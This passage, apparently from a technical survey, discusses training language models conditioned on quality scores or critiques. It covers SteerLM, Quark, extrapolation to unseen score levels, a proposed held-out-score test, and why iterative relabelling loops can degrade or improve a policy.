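Response quality follows the requested score. By the length-corrected measure, however, the relabelled model did better than the ordinary DPO model even when asked for a 6. About 4 of its 10 points of improvement therefore came from the training rather than from requesting a high score. By the uncorrected measure, requesting a 6 gave slightly worse results than ordinary DPO, so this split depends on how much one trusts the length correction.

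Qwen2-7B still won 29.6% of comparisons when it was trained on relabelled pairs from only half of the dataset, which kept the total number of pairs the same. The extra pairs therefore explain little of the gain. Leaving out the targets that came from high-scoring rejected answers lowered the win rate to 29.4%, while leaving out those from low-scoring ones raised it slightly, to 31.8%, so the poorest examples contributed nothing measurable, as in the robot experiments. Finer scales did a little better than coarse ones, with win rates of 29.9% for scores from 1 to 5 and 31.8% for scores from 1 to 100.

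Another experiment started from an earlier model, Zephyr-SFT, and compared relabelling with SteerLM on the same data. Without length correction, the relabelled model won 13.4% of comparisons, SteerLM 8.2% and ordinary DPO 8.6%. This suggests that contrasting two answers under the same target score teaches the meaning of the score better than predicting one answer at a time, although the relabelled model's answers were also the longest.

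### High targets on several attributes

When a request can specify scores for several labels, a user can ask for a combination that hardly any text has. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers have the top helpfulness score and 50 have the lowest verbosity score. If the two scores were unrelated, about 10 answers would have both. If helpful answers tend to be longer, only 2 may have both. Each score is then well supported on its own, with coverage of 20% for helpfulness and 5% for verbosity, but the combination has coverage of 0.2%.

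In Wang and colleagues' human ratings, helpfulness correlated at 0.85 with correctness but only 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity. Their standard request set all five attributes to 4, the top score. Complexity averaged 1.4 and verbosity 1.5, so a 4 on either was about three standard deviations above the mean. It is unclear how often a training answer had the top score on all five, so the request's good result could reflect a rare combination in the training data, successful extrapolation, or some labels having little effect on the model.

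Their other tests suggest that some labels affected the answers more than others. Raising the requested verbosity increased the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters, while raising the requested complexity increased the reading level by only 0.6 of a school year. Removing the helpfulness label from training lowered the MT Bench score from 7.54 to 7.17 but raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.561 to 0.575. Wang and colleagues infer from this that optimising only for helpfulness may make answers somewhat less correct, but a difference of 0.014 between two training runs is weak evidence.

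For some attributes, the highest score is not the best one. In *AMoPO* (2025), GPT-4o rates verbosity from 0 to 4. Only answers that are particularly long for what the prompt asked get a 4, and a succinct answer can get a 0 even if it is wrong. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) therefore treats a preference for more verbosity and a preference for less as separate objectives. It sorts pairs of answers by whether helpfulness and the second objective favour the same answer. Reversing the preference for verbosity turns agreement into conflict, so whether objectives conflict depends on what the user wants as well as on the attributes.

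An ordinary prompt can also specify conflicting attributes. *C³TG* (2025) compares three ways to rewrite a story to match stated attribute strengths: instructing a model, combining several models' predictions for each token, and the paper's own two-stage method. In three case studies, the instructed model wrote fluently but missed at least one target, and combining predictions often damaged the style. The two-stage method did best, but the test was small, and the method's developers chose the three stories.

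Attributes that usually rise together cause less difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B five targets, including honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, it won 56.6% of length-corrected comparisons. It won 48.7% when given a single overall score from the same scorer.

Style is probably the easiest thing to request more of. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), raising the playfulness setting turned a textbook definition of a language model into a comparison with a chatty librarian. *SteerLM*'s format is still a standard baseline for such methods. *Steerable by Design* (2026), for example, uses a version of that format as a baseline for a model trained to respond to signals extracted from the reply itself.

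### Lengths and star ratings outside the training range

Unlike the experiments above, *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control* (Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) tests requests for values left out of training. The researchers trained small networks on part of a property's range and requested values from the rest. They did this for three properties: text length in words, how much a paraphrase differs from the original, and the star rating of a restaurant review.

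They compared four ways of feeding the number to the network. One learns a separate vector for each value. Another encodes the number as a set of waves of different frequencies, a common way to represent word positions. The other two use the number itself, either once or copied many times to fill a vector. The table shows how often the output had exactly the requested value, as a percentage:

| Network | Trained on | Asked for | Learned vector | Waves | Number | Repeated number |
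|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Up to 20 words | 21 to 30 | 10 | 9 | 93 | 100 |
| LSTM | 7 to 30 words | Under 7 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 55 |
| LSTM | 2 to 5 stars | 1 | 1 | 37 | 20 | 35 |
| LSTM | 1 to 3 stars | 4 or 5 | 14 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Transformer | Up to 20 words | 21 to 30 | 11 | 13 | 62 | 8 |
| Transformer | 7 to 30 words | Under 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Transformer | 2 to 5 stars | 1 | 4 | 15 | – | 36 |
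| Transformer | 1 to 3 stars | 4 or 5 | 2 | 20 | – | 18 |

An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The researchers conclude that writing the score as a plain number, either once or repeated, extrapolates most reliably. Learned vectors failed to extrapolate, as expected, because training never fitted the vectors for unseen scores.

The near-perfect results for longer sentences are partly due to the task. At every word, the network also received the current length of its output, so it could learn a rule such as "stop when the current length equals the requested length", which works as well at 30 words as at 15. Even so, the Transformer was erratic. With the plain number, it hit 62% of the longer lengths when generating sentences freely but only 1% when paraphrasing questions, where the LSTM hit 95%.

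Star ratings have no such rule, and they are more like quality scores. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick expected the difficulty to come mostly from strongly positive or negative words that were absent from the training data. When models trained on reviews of up to 3 stars were asked for 4 or 5, at most 20% of their reviews had the right rating, which is no better than picking one of the five ratings at random. For ratings in the training range, about 50% were right.

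The size of the errors also suggests that the LSTM given the plain number did little better than a model that always wrote 3-star reviews, the highest rating in its training data. Its mean squared error was 2.2. Always writing 3-star reviews would give an error of 1 on requests for a 4 and 4 on requests for a 5, or 2.5 on average if both requests were equally common. The best Transformer did somewhat better, with an error of 1.8. All these figures are less certain because the classifier that judged the reviews was right only about 65% of the time. The researchers print some clearly positive reviews from a model trained without any, but they describe these examples as cherry-picked.

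Unlike these networks, a large pretrained model processes the text "10" using vectors already fitted in pretraining, and much of the pretraining text relates 10 to 9 and to the top of a scale. Zhang and colleagues' prompt also states that 10 is the highest score. The model could therefore use what it learned in pretraining to interpret a request for a 10, even if no fine-tuning example had that score. Whether this helps depends on how a request for quality affects a model that was never trained on score labels.

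### Quality demands in ordinary prompts

A phrase such as "expert answer" can work like a weak score label. Suppose that 10% of the answers in the training text are excellent, and that the phrase accompanies 5% of the excellent answers and 4% of the others. Conditioning on the phrase raises the share of excellent answers to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.04} \approx 12\% .$$

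A label from an accurate scorer would raise quality much more than a phrase asking for a high score. The phrase may also be more closely related to something other than quality, such as a confident tone or technical vocabulary, in which case the request mainly changes that feature. Later training to follow instructions complicates this, since it can teach a model to respond to phrases in ways that couldn't be predicted from the original training text.

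Zhang and colleagues requested a 10 from a Qwen2-7B model that had been trained with ordinary DPO and not on score labels. The request raised its win rate by 3.0 percentage points with the length correction and 1.4 without it. Training on score labels and requesting a 10 raised the win rate by 9.7 and 8.2 points, respectively. These results come from one small model on one benchmark, but they can be compared directly because the base model, data and benchmark were the same.

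Expert personas, such as "you are an experienced physician", are a less direct way to ask for quality. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compares four prompting conditions on 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in six domains, with a language model as a blind judge. Overall differences were small, but the character of the answers changed considerably. Personas worked best for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology. Choosing a more suitable role for each question did not remove the trade-offs. The questions were synthetic and the study covered few models, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

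*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) uses a paired design, in which a model does the same task with and without a persona. It measures the depth of expert content, whether the answer completes the procedure, how often the model invents specific real-world details, and whether it follows strict instructions. A judge who looked only at the first two might miss the loss of reliability. According to its review of earlier work, Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that personas had small, unpredictable effects on multiple-choice accuracy, and a 2026 study called PRISM found that they helped on tasks that depend on alignment training but hurt on tasks that require recalling knowledge.

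We would expect this pattern if a persona selects a way of writing. A role can improve an answer to a patient's question by making it better organised and more careful about warnings, but it cannot supply a fact that the model doesn't have. Persona experiments do not settle whether promising a reward, such as a tip for a perfect answer, has any effect. Like a persona, a promise is a phrase whose meaning comes from surrounding text, and the same paired design could test its effect, provided the evaluation separates accuracy from length and tone.

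### A test with a held-out score

A clean test of extrapolation would remove the top score from the training data and then ask for it. With answers scored from 1 to 10, the steps would be:

1. Discard every answer with a 10, and train a model on the rest with their labels.
2. Ask this model for a 10, and separately for a 9, the highest label it has seen.
3. Train another copy of the starting model by top-fraction imitation, using only the answers that scored 9.
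4. Apply best-of-$n$ sampling to the model asked for a 9, with the training scorer choosing among the answers.
5. Have a judge that played no part in the labelling grade all the answers, with the same sampling temperature throughout and a correction for length.

If requesting a 10 gives better answers than requesting a 9, the model has extrapolated beyond the scores it was trained on. If the answers improve according to the training scorer but not the independent judge, they probably exploit more of the scorer's errors. Comparing the model with one trained to imitate only the highest-scoring answers shows whether the score labels helped.

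When answers are easy to score, best-of-$n$ sampling is a baseline for judging whether extrapolation is useful. Suppose one in 100 answers to a request for a 9 deserves a 10. Sixteen draws then contain at least one such answer 15% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{16}$). If a perfect scorer picks the best draw, a request for a 10 would have to succeed more than 15% of the time to do better.

A pretrained model already associates "10" with the top of a scale, so a good result in this test might come from the number's ordinary meaning rather than from score training. Relabeling the scores as 41 to 50 and removing the examples scored 50 would weaken that association while keeping the order of the scores. Giving the same request to a model without score training would measure the effect of any association that remains.

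The other difficulty is that discarding the answers with the highest scores can leave many of the best answers in the training data, because scores contain errors. If quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, discarding the top 2.3% of answers by score leaves about two thirds of the answers that are truly in the top 2.3%. An improvement would then show that the model can exceed the scores in its training data, but not that it can write better answers than any it has seen. Having the independent judge grade a large sample of the training answers would help distinguish these two possibilities.

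The main studies of text with numerical or good/bad labels each satisfy some parts of the test:

| Study | Requests a removed level | Grading independent of the labels | Compares with lower labels | Top-fraction imitation | Best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | No | No, the same scorer | No | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes, people and TruthfulQA | Only for verbosity and complexity | No | No |
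| Zhang and colleagues | No, 10 was rare | Partly, through academic tests | Yes, 8 and 6 | No | No |
| Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick | Yes | Yes, word counts or a separate classifier | Partly, with results for seen values | No | No |

Only Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick remove a score level from the training data and then request it. But their scores are star ratings, which describe the reviewer's opinion of a restaurant rather than the quality of the review. A scathing review can be better written than an enthusiastic one, so their results concern unseen properties of text more than unseen quality.

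Zhang and colleagues' setup would need the fewest changes to complete the test. Their data already contain scores, their prompt already states a target, and they have shown that the model responds to it. A researcher could remove every UltraFeedback pair that includes a 10, repeat the training, and compare requests for a 10, a 9 and an 8 with the two simpler methods. Because GPT-4 supplied the original scores, people would have to grade the responses, or the test would have to use questions with checkable answers.

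## Raising the top score by generating and rescoring new outputs

A developer who can score new outputs doesn't have to rely on extrapolation. The developer can request the highest score in the training data, rather than a 10 that no example reached, then generate many outputs and score them. The developer adds any output that beats the old maximum to the training data, labeled with its actual score, and retrains the model. The model has now trained on examples of a higher score, so the developer can request that score and repeat the process.

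In the example of the thousand answers, the best score was 8. Suppose we ask the model for 1,000 new answers that score 8, and 1% of them earn a 9. The dataset then has ten 9s among 2,000 answers, which raises the coverage of 9s from zero to 0.5%. If we next ask for 1,000 answers that score 9, and 1% of them earn a 10, we get about ten 10s. After two rounds and 2,000 new ratings, the request for a 10 is no longer an undefined 0/0.

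### Variation around the current best

The scorer picks out any answers better than an 8, so the model's answers only need to vary enough to include a few of these. The model doesn't have to infer what a 9 looks like. Each round works like best-of-$n$ sampling, except that training also improves the answers to later requests.

Exact conditioning on a single score can't supply the variation. If the scorer is consistent, a model that had learned the distribution perfectly would answer a request for exactly 8 with only 8s, and the loop would immediately stop improving scores. A request for "at least 8" also allows higher scores. Suppose the original writers would produce a 9 once in 3,600 answers, so that a sample of 1,000 would contain no 9s about three-quarters of the time. Exact conditioning on a score of at least 8 would make 9s about 35 times as likely, so roughly 1% of new answers would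 earn a 9. A real model trained on a sample without 9s gets near this figure only if it also gives some probability to answers that resemble the 8s without copying them.

The loop stalls when no new sample scores higher than the current best, because there are then no higher-scoring examples to use in retraining. This may happen because nothing better exists, because the model's answers have become too similar, or because the developer sampled too few of them.

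### Quark

In 2022, Lu, Welleck and colleagues, in *Quark*, applied this loop to GPT-2, an early language model, to make it write less offensive text. The name is short for Quantized Reward Konditioning. The method starts with a pool of texts that the original model wrote, each with a score from an automatic scorer, and then repeats three steps:

1. Quantization: sort the pool by score and divide it into $K$ equal groups. Each group has its own reward token, from $r_1$ for the worst texts to $r_K$ for the best.
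2. Learning: train the model to write each text given its prompt and its group's token.
3. Exploration: put the top token in front of each training prompt, generate new texts, score them and add them to the pool.

In use, the model always receives the top token. If $D_k$ is group $k$, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the trained one, the learning step maximises

$$\mathbb E_{k}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in D_k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k)\;-\;\lambda\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, r_k)\big)\Big].$$

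The first term is the ordinary score-conditioned objective, with every group drawn equally often. The second term penalizes moving away from the original model, and the algorithm calculates this penalty exactly at each token.

The labels are relative, so the top token never refers to an unseen score. With five groups, it always stands for the best fifth of the pool. As better texts arrive, they push older ones into lower groups, and the top token comes to stand for higher scores. Marks prefers this kind of percentile target.

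The researchers trained on 85,000 prompts and tested on 10,000 others, with 25 continuations for each. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The comparison method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models.

| Model | Toxic, prompts like those in training | Toxic, story-writing prompts | Perplexity, prompts like those in training |
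|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 61.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 4.8% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 1.8% | 12.5 |

The same toxicity scorer supplied the training scores and the test results, so the human comparisons matter more. On prompts like those in training, people judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%. When they compared Quark with PPO, they judged each method's text less toxic in 12% of pairs. On story-writing prompts, they favoured Quark in 15% of pairs and PPO in 8%. Quark did about as well as reinforcement learning with PPO, with fewer parameters and a shorter training time.

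Quark did less well at reducing repetition. Human judges gave it an overall rating of 2.77, compared with 3.00 for unlikelihood training, which directly penalises repeated words. The two methods combined were rated 3.87.

### Which parts of the loop matter

Lu and colleagues also changed one or two parts of the method at a time. Diversity here is the number of different two-token sequences relative to the length of the text.

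| New samples come from | Model trains on | Toxic | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top token | All five groups | 3.5% | 12.7 | 0.79 |
| A random token | All five groups | 10.9% | 12.4 | 0.80 |
| The original GPT-2 | All five groups | 18.3% | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| The top token | The top group only | 1.4% | 21.9 | 0.43 |
| The model without tokens | The top group only | 14.6% | 14.2 | 0.73 |

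When all the samples came from the original GPT-2, the model still learned from score labels and was still given the top-score token when generating, but its toxicity rate was five times as high. Most of the benefit beyond ordinary conditioning therefore came from drawing new samples from the current model with the top-score token.

Training on the top group alone is top-fraction imitation inside the loop. It gave the lowest toxicity, but perplexity rose sharply and diversity nearly halved, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. Discarding the poorer examples does little harm when the data are fixed, as the robot experiments showed, but in a loop it also removes variation that later rounds depend on. The paper does not explain why the run in the last row differed from the other run on the top group. The two should have behaved alike, because a token that never changes carries no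 information.

Toxicity fell over the iterations for every token, including the one for the worst group. Dividing the pool into more groups also lowered toxicity but made the language slightly worse, as we would expect when the top token stands for rarer outputs.

### Critiques in place of scores

A reader can't tell from a score of 6 whether an answer was wrong or merely long-winded. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu et al., 2025) therefore conditions on a written critique. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) places such methods at one end of a spectrum from full critiques to single numbers.

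Let $\pi_0$ be the model that wrote the answers and $P(c \mid x, y)$ the probability that a reviewer gives answer $y$ the critique $c$. With unlimited data, training on answers given their critiques produces the feedback-conditional policy

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,P(c \mid x, y),$$

which is the Bayes formula with a critique where the score used to be. Luo and colleagues show that, for a favourable critique $c^+$, this policy also maximises the average of $\log P(c^+ \mid x, y)$ minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi_0$. Conditioning thus solves a second optimisation problem besides the chi-squared one that Russo found.

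In the offline stage, a 7-billion-parameter model first answers each training question eight times. The researchers drop questions where the answers were all right or all wrong. For each remaining question, they keep one right and one wrong answer and have GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write a critique of each. The 7-billion-parameter model then learns to write each answer when given its critique followed by the question.

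In the online stage, the model receives a favourable critique from a stored collection and writes new answers. GPT-5-nano critiques each answer, and the model trains on the answer with the new critique as its label. If the model is asked for a "correct and clear" answer but writes a muddled one, it trains on that answer as an example of a muddled answer. The earliest return-conditioned systems relabelled their own runs in the same way.

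The main comparison is with filtered fine-tuning, which imitates only the correct answers, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same question. The figures are average accuracies in percent:

| Training | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
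| Critiques, offline stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Critiques, offline and online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

On fixed data, conditioning on critiques was slightly worse than filtering. The online stage then added 9.9 points in mathematics and 4.3 in general reasoning, bringing the method level with GRPO. Its 0.3-point lead in mathematics depends on the settings, because a version that took one training step per round instead of four averaged 35.3. The method also relied on scores more than the paper's title suggests, since the researchers used correctness to choose the offline answers and GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to choose the favourable critiques.

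The model did respond to its labels. On one mathematics test it answered 68.5% of questions correctly when given a favourable critique and 17.1% when given a harsh one. A critique that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 23% to 74%.

When the favourable critiques in the loop included praise for brevity, short answers earned more of that praise, training made the next answers even shorter, and the loss became unstable. After critiques about length were removed, answers grew steadily longer instead. A request that would do little harm once can therefore change outputs a lot when each round builds on the last. Raising the target score each round compounds the scorer's errors in the same way.

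### How averaging can make a policy worse

The loop can also make a good policy worse. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that amounts to two buttons and two lamps. Each button lights its own lamp 60% of the time and the other lamp otherwise. Each request names one of the two lamps with equal probability. The best policy is always to press the matching button, which succeeds 60% of the time.

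Suppose the loop starts with this perfect policy. Because the requests are evenly divided, the new data contain equally many presses of each button. The training labels record which lamp lit up and ignore which lamp the request named. Of the cases in which lamp 1 lit up, 60% began with button 1 and 40% with button 2. The retrained model therefore presses the matching button only 60% of the time, and its success rate is

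$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52 .$$

Further rounds leave it at 52%, since the two buttons remain equally common in the data. A loop that starts with random presses rises from 50% to the same 52%. More data would not help, because these figures are calculated from exact probabilities. Although the title contains the word "diverge", the loop in this example settles on the wrong policy after one round.

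Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, also from 2022, explain the loss by splitting each round into two steps. Let $\pi_n(a \mid s, e)$ be the current policy for target $e$, and let $p(e \mid s)$ be the share of visits to state $s$ that occur under that target:

$$\underbrace{\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_e p(e \mid s)\,\pi_n(a \mid s, e)}_{\text{averaging}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s, e) \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s)\,P_\beta(e \mid s, a)}_{\text{improvement}}$$

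The second step is ordinary conditioning, and the new policy for a target is never worse at reaching it than the average policy $\beta$. But $\beta$ may be much worse than the policy the model already had for that target. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a round can lower performance, and that in some environments every round lowers it further.

Averaging does harm when different targets take the agent through the same states but require different actions there. In a small navigation task where one goal was requested nine times as often as another, the loop learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one. If the targets call for similar actions, pooling the data helps because it gives more examples of each. If they lead the agent to different states, there is nothing to average.

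Their remedy is to train a second model on the same actions without any target, which estimates $\beta$. Dividing the conditioned policy by it leaves only the effect of the target, and multiplying by the previous policy for that target restores what averaging lost:

$$\tilde\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s, e) \;\propto\; \pi_n(a \mid s, e)\,\frac{\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s, e)}{\beta(a \mid s)} .$$

In the button example, a perfect policy stays perfect. On five simulated control tasks, the correction made a median difference of 3%. The median gain rose to 149% when the researchers skewed the actions in the data and to 62% when they skewed the goals. They suggest that standard benchmarks may be accidentally easy for the uncorrected loop because their data are close to uniform.

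### One target at a time

Russo's guarantee that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate is consistent with these failures. His theorem compares the new policy with the behaviour policy, which is the average of the policies for the different targets when there are several. If every request in the loop has the same target, averaging changes nothing, and each round improves on the one before. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a loop with one target reaches the optimal policy if every update is exact.

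The buttons show the difference. If every request names lamp 1, each round multiplies the odds of pressing button 1 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The success rates are:

| Round | Both lamps, starting from the best policy | Both lamps, starting from random presses | Lamp 1 only, starting from random presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 52% | 52% | 53.8% |
| 5 | 52% | 52% | 57.7% |
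| 10 | 52% | 52% | 59.7% |

Repetition also turns the tiny gain in Russo's two-lever example into a large one, though slowly. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better lever by 0.505/0.495, so it takes about 230 rounds before it is chosen 99% of the time.

Quark comes close to this favourable case because it explores only with the top token. Exploring with random tokens instead, which spreads the requests over five targets, tripled toxicity. But Quark also keeps old samples in its pool, which is another kind of averaging. Suppose a lamp-1 policy already presses the right button 90% of the time, and half its training pool consists of random presses from the first round. The pool then contains the right button 70% of the time, and conditioning raises this only to 78%. This is consistent with Russo's theorem, because 78% is better than the pool, but it is worse than the 90% the policy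 had already reached.

In a deterministic environment, averaging does not harm an exact model. If each button always lit its own lamp, every case where lamp 1 lit up would begin with button 1, however the pool was mixed. Štrupl and colleagues prove this for deterministic environments in general in their 2025 sequel. If the first policy gives every action some probability, then from the first round onwards the conditioned policy carries out every request that the data cover.

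That theorem assumes unlimited data, so the training set already contains every score the first policy could produce, and later rounds add nothing. Text generation with a consistent scorer meets the theorem's condition on chance, but a developer with 1,000 answers is far from having unlimited data. For language models, the loop is useful in practice because it can find rare answers that the first sample missed and give an imperfect model more examples of them.

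Raising the target also changes the event that Russo's guarantee covers. When the target moves from "at least 8" to "at least 9", the guarantee no longer covers outputs that score 8, and the average score can fall if chance affects the scores.

### The link to REINFORCE

With a single success criterion, the loop is closely related to REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE samples outputs from the current model and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected reward. When the reward $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward is the success rate $\rho$, and its gradient is

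$$\nabla\rho = \mathbb E\Big[R \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Now take the loss for imitating successes, $\ell$, which is the average of $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ over successful outputs only. Restricting an average to successes is the same as multiplying by $R$ and dividing by the success rate. Before the parameters have moved from those that generated the data, Russo therefore obtains

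$$-\nabla \ell = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\nabla\rho .$$

The imitation gradient points in the same direction as the REINFORCE gradient and, at a success rate of 2.8%, is about 36 times as long. A developer who takes one training step on the successes and then generates fresh outputs is therefore running REINFORCE with a different step size.

A second step on the same data is still a valid step towards the success-conditioned version of the earlier model, but it is no longer a REINFORCE step, because the model has changed since it produced the outputs. Generating and scoring outputs often takes far more resources than training on them, so Russo sees reusing the data as a practical advantage.

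The same algebra shows why the fresh labels in the critique loop are essential. Suppose the model trained on its own answers to a request for praise and labelled every one with the praise it had asked for. Each answer would count equally, and the expected gradient would be

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla\sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0,$$

because probabilities always sum to 1. On average the model would learn nothing. It learns because some answers receive a different critique from the one requested, and those answers no longer count as examples of the praise.

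### Losing an action for good

Russo notes that nothing in the loop forces the model to explore, so progress could stall on a degenerate policy. This can happen by chance in a finite sample. If an action appears in 5% of successes and a round yields only 20 successes, there is a 36% chance that none of them includes it. A model that fits those 20 exactly gives the action zero probability, and no later request can bring it back, even if it was the first step towards a much better output.

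Russo suggests adding exploration while collecting data, separately from the policy that the model is learning. Štrupl and colleagues' most general analysis covers a version of the loop that mixes each new policy with random choice, which keeps every action possible. Quark's penalty has a similar effect in principle, because $\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$ becomes infinite if the trained model gives zero probability to a token that the original model could produce. In Quark's experiments, removing the penalty left diversity at 0.79, while training on the top group alone cut it to 0.43. Keeping the lower-scoring texts, each under its own label, therefore preserved more variety than the penalty did.
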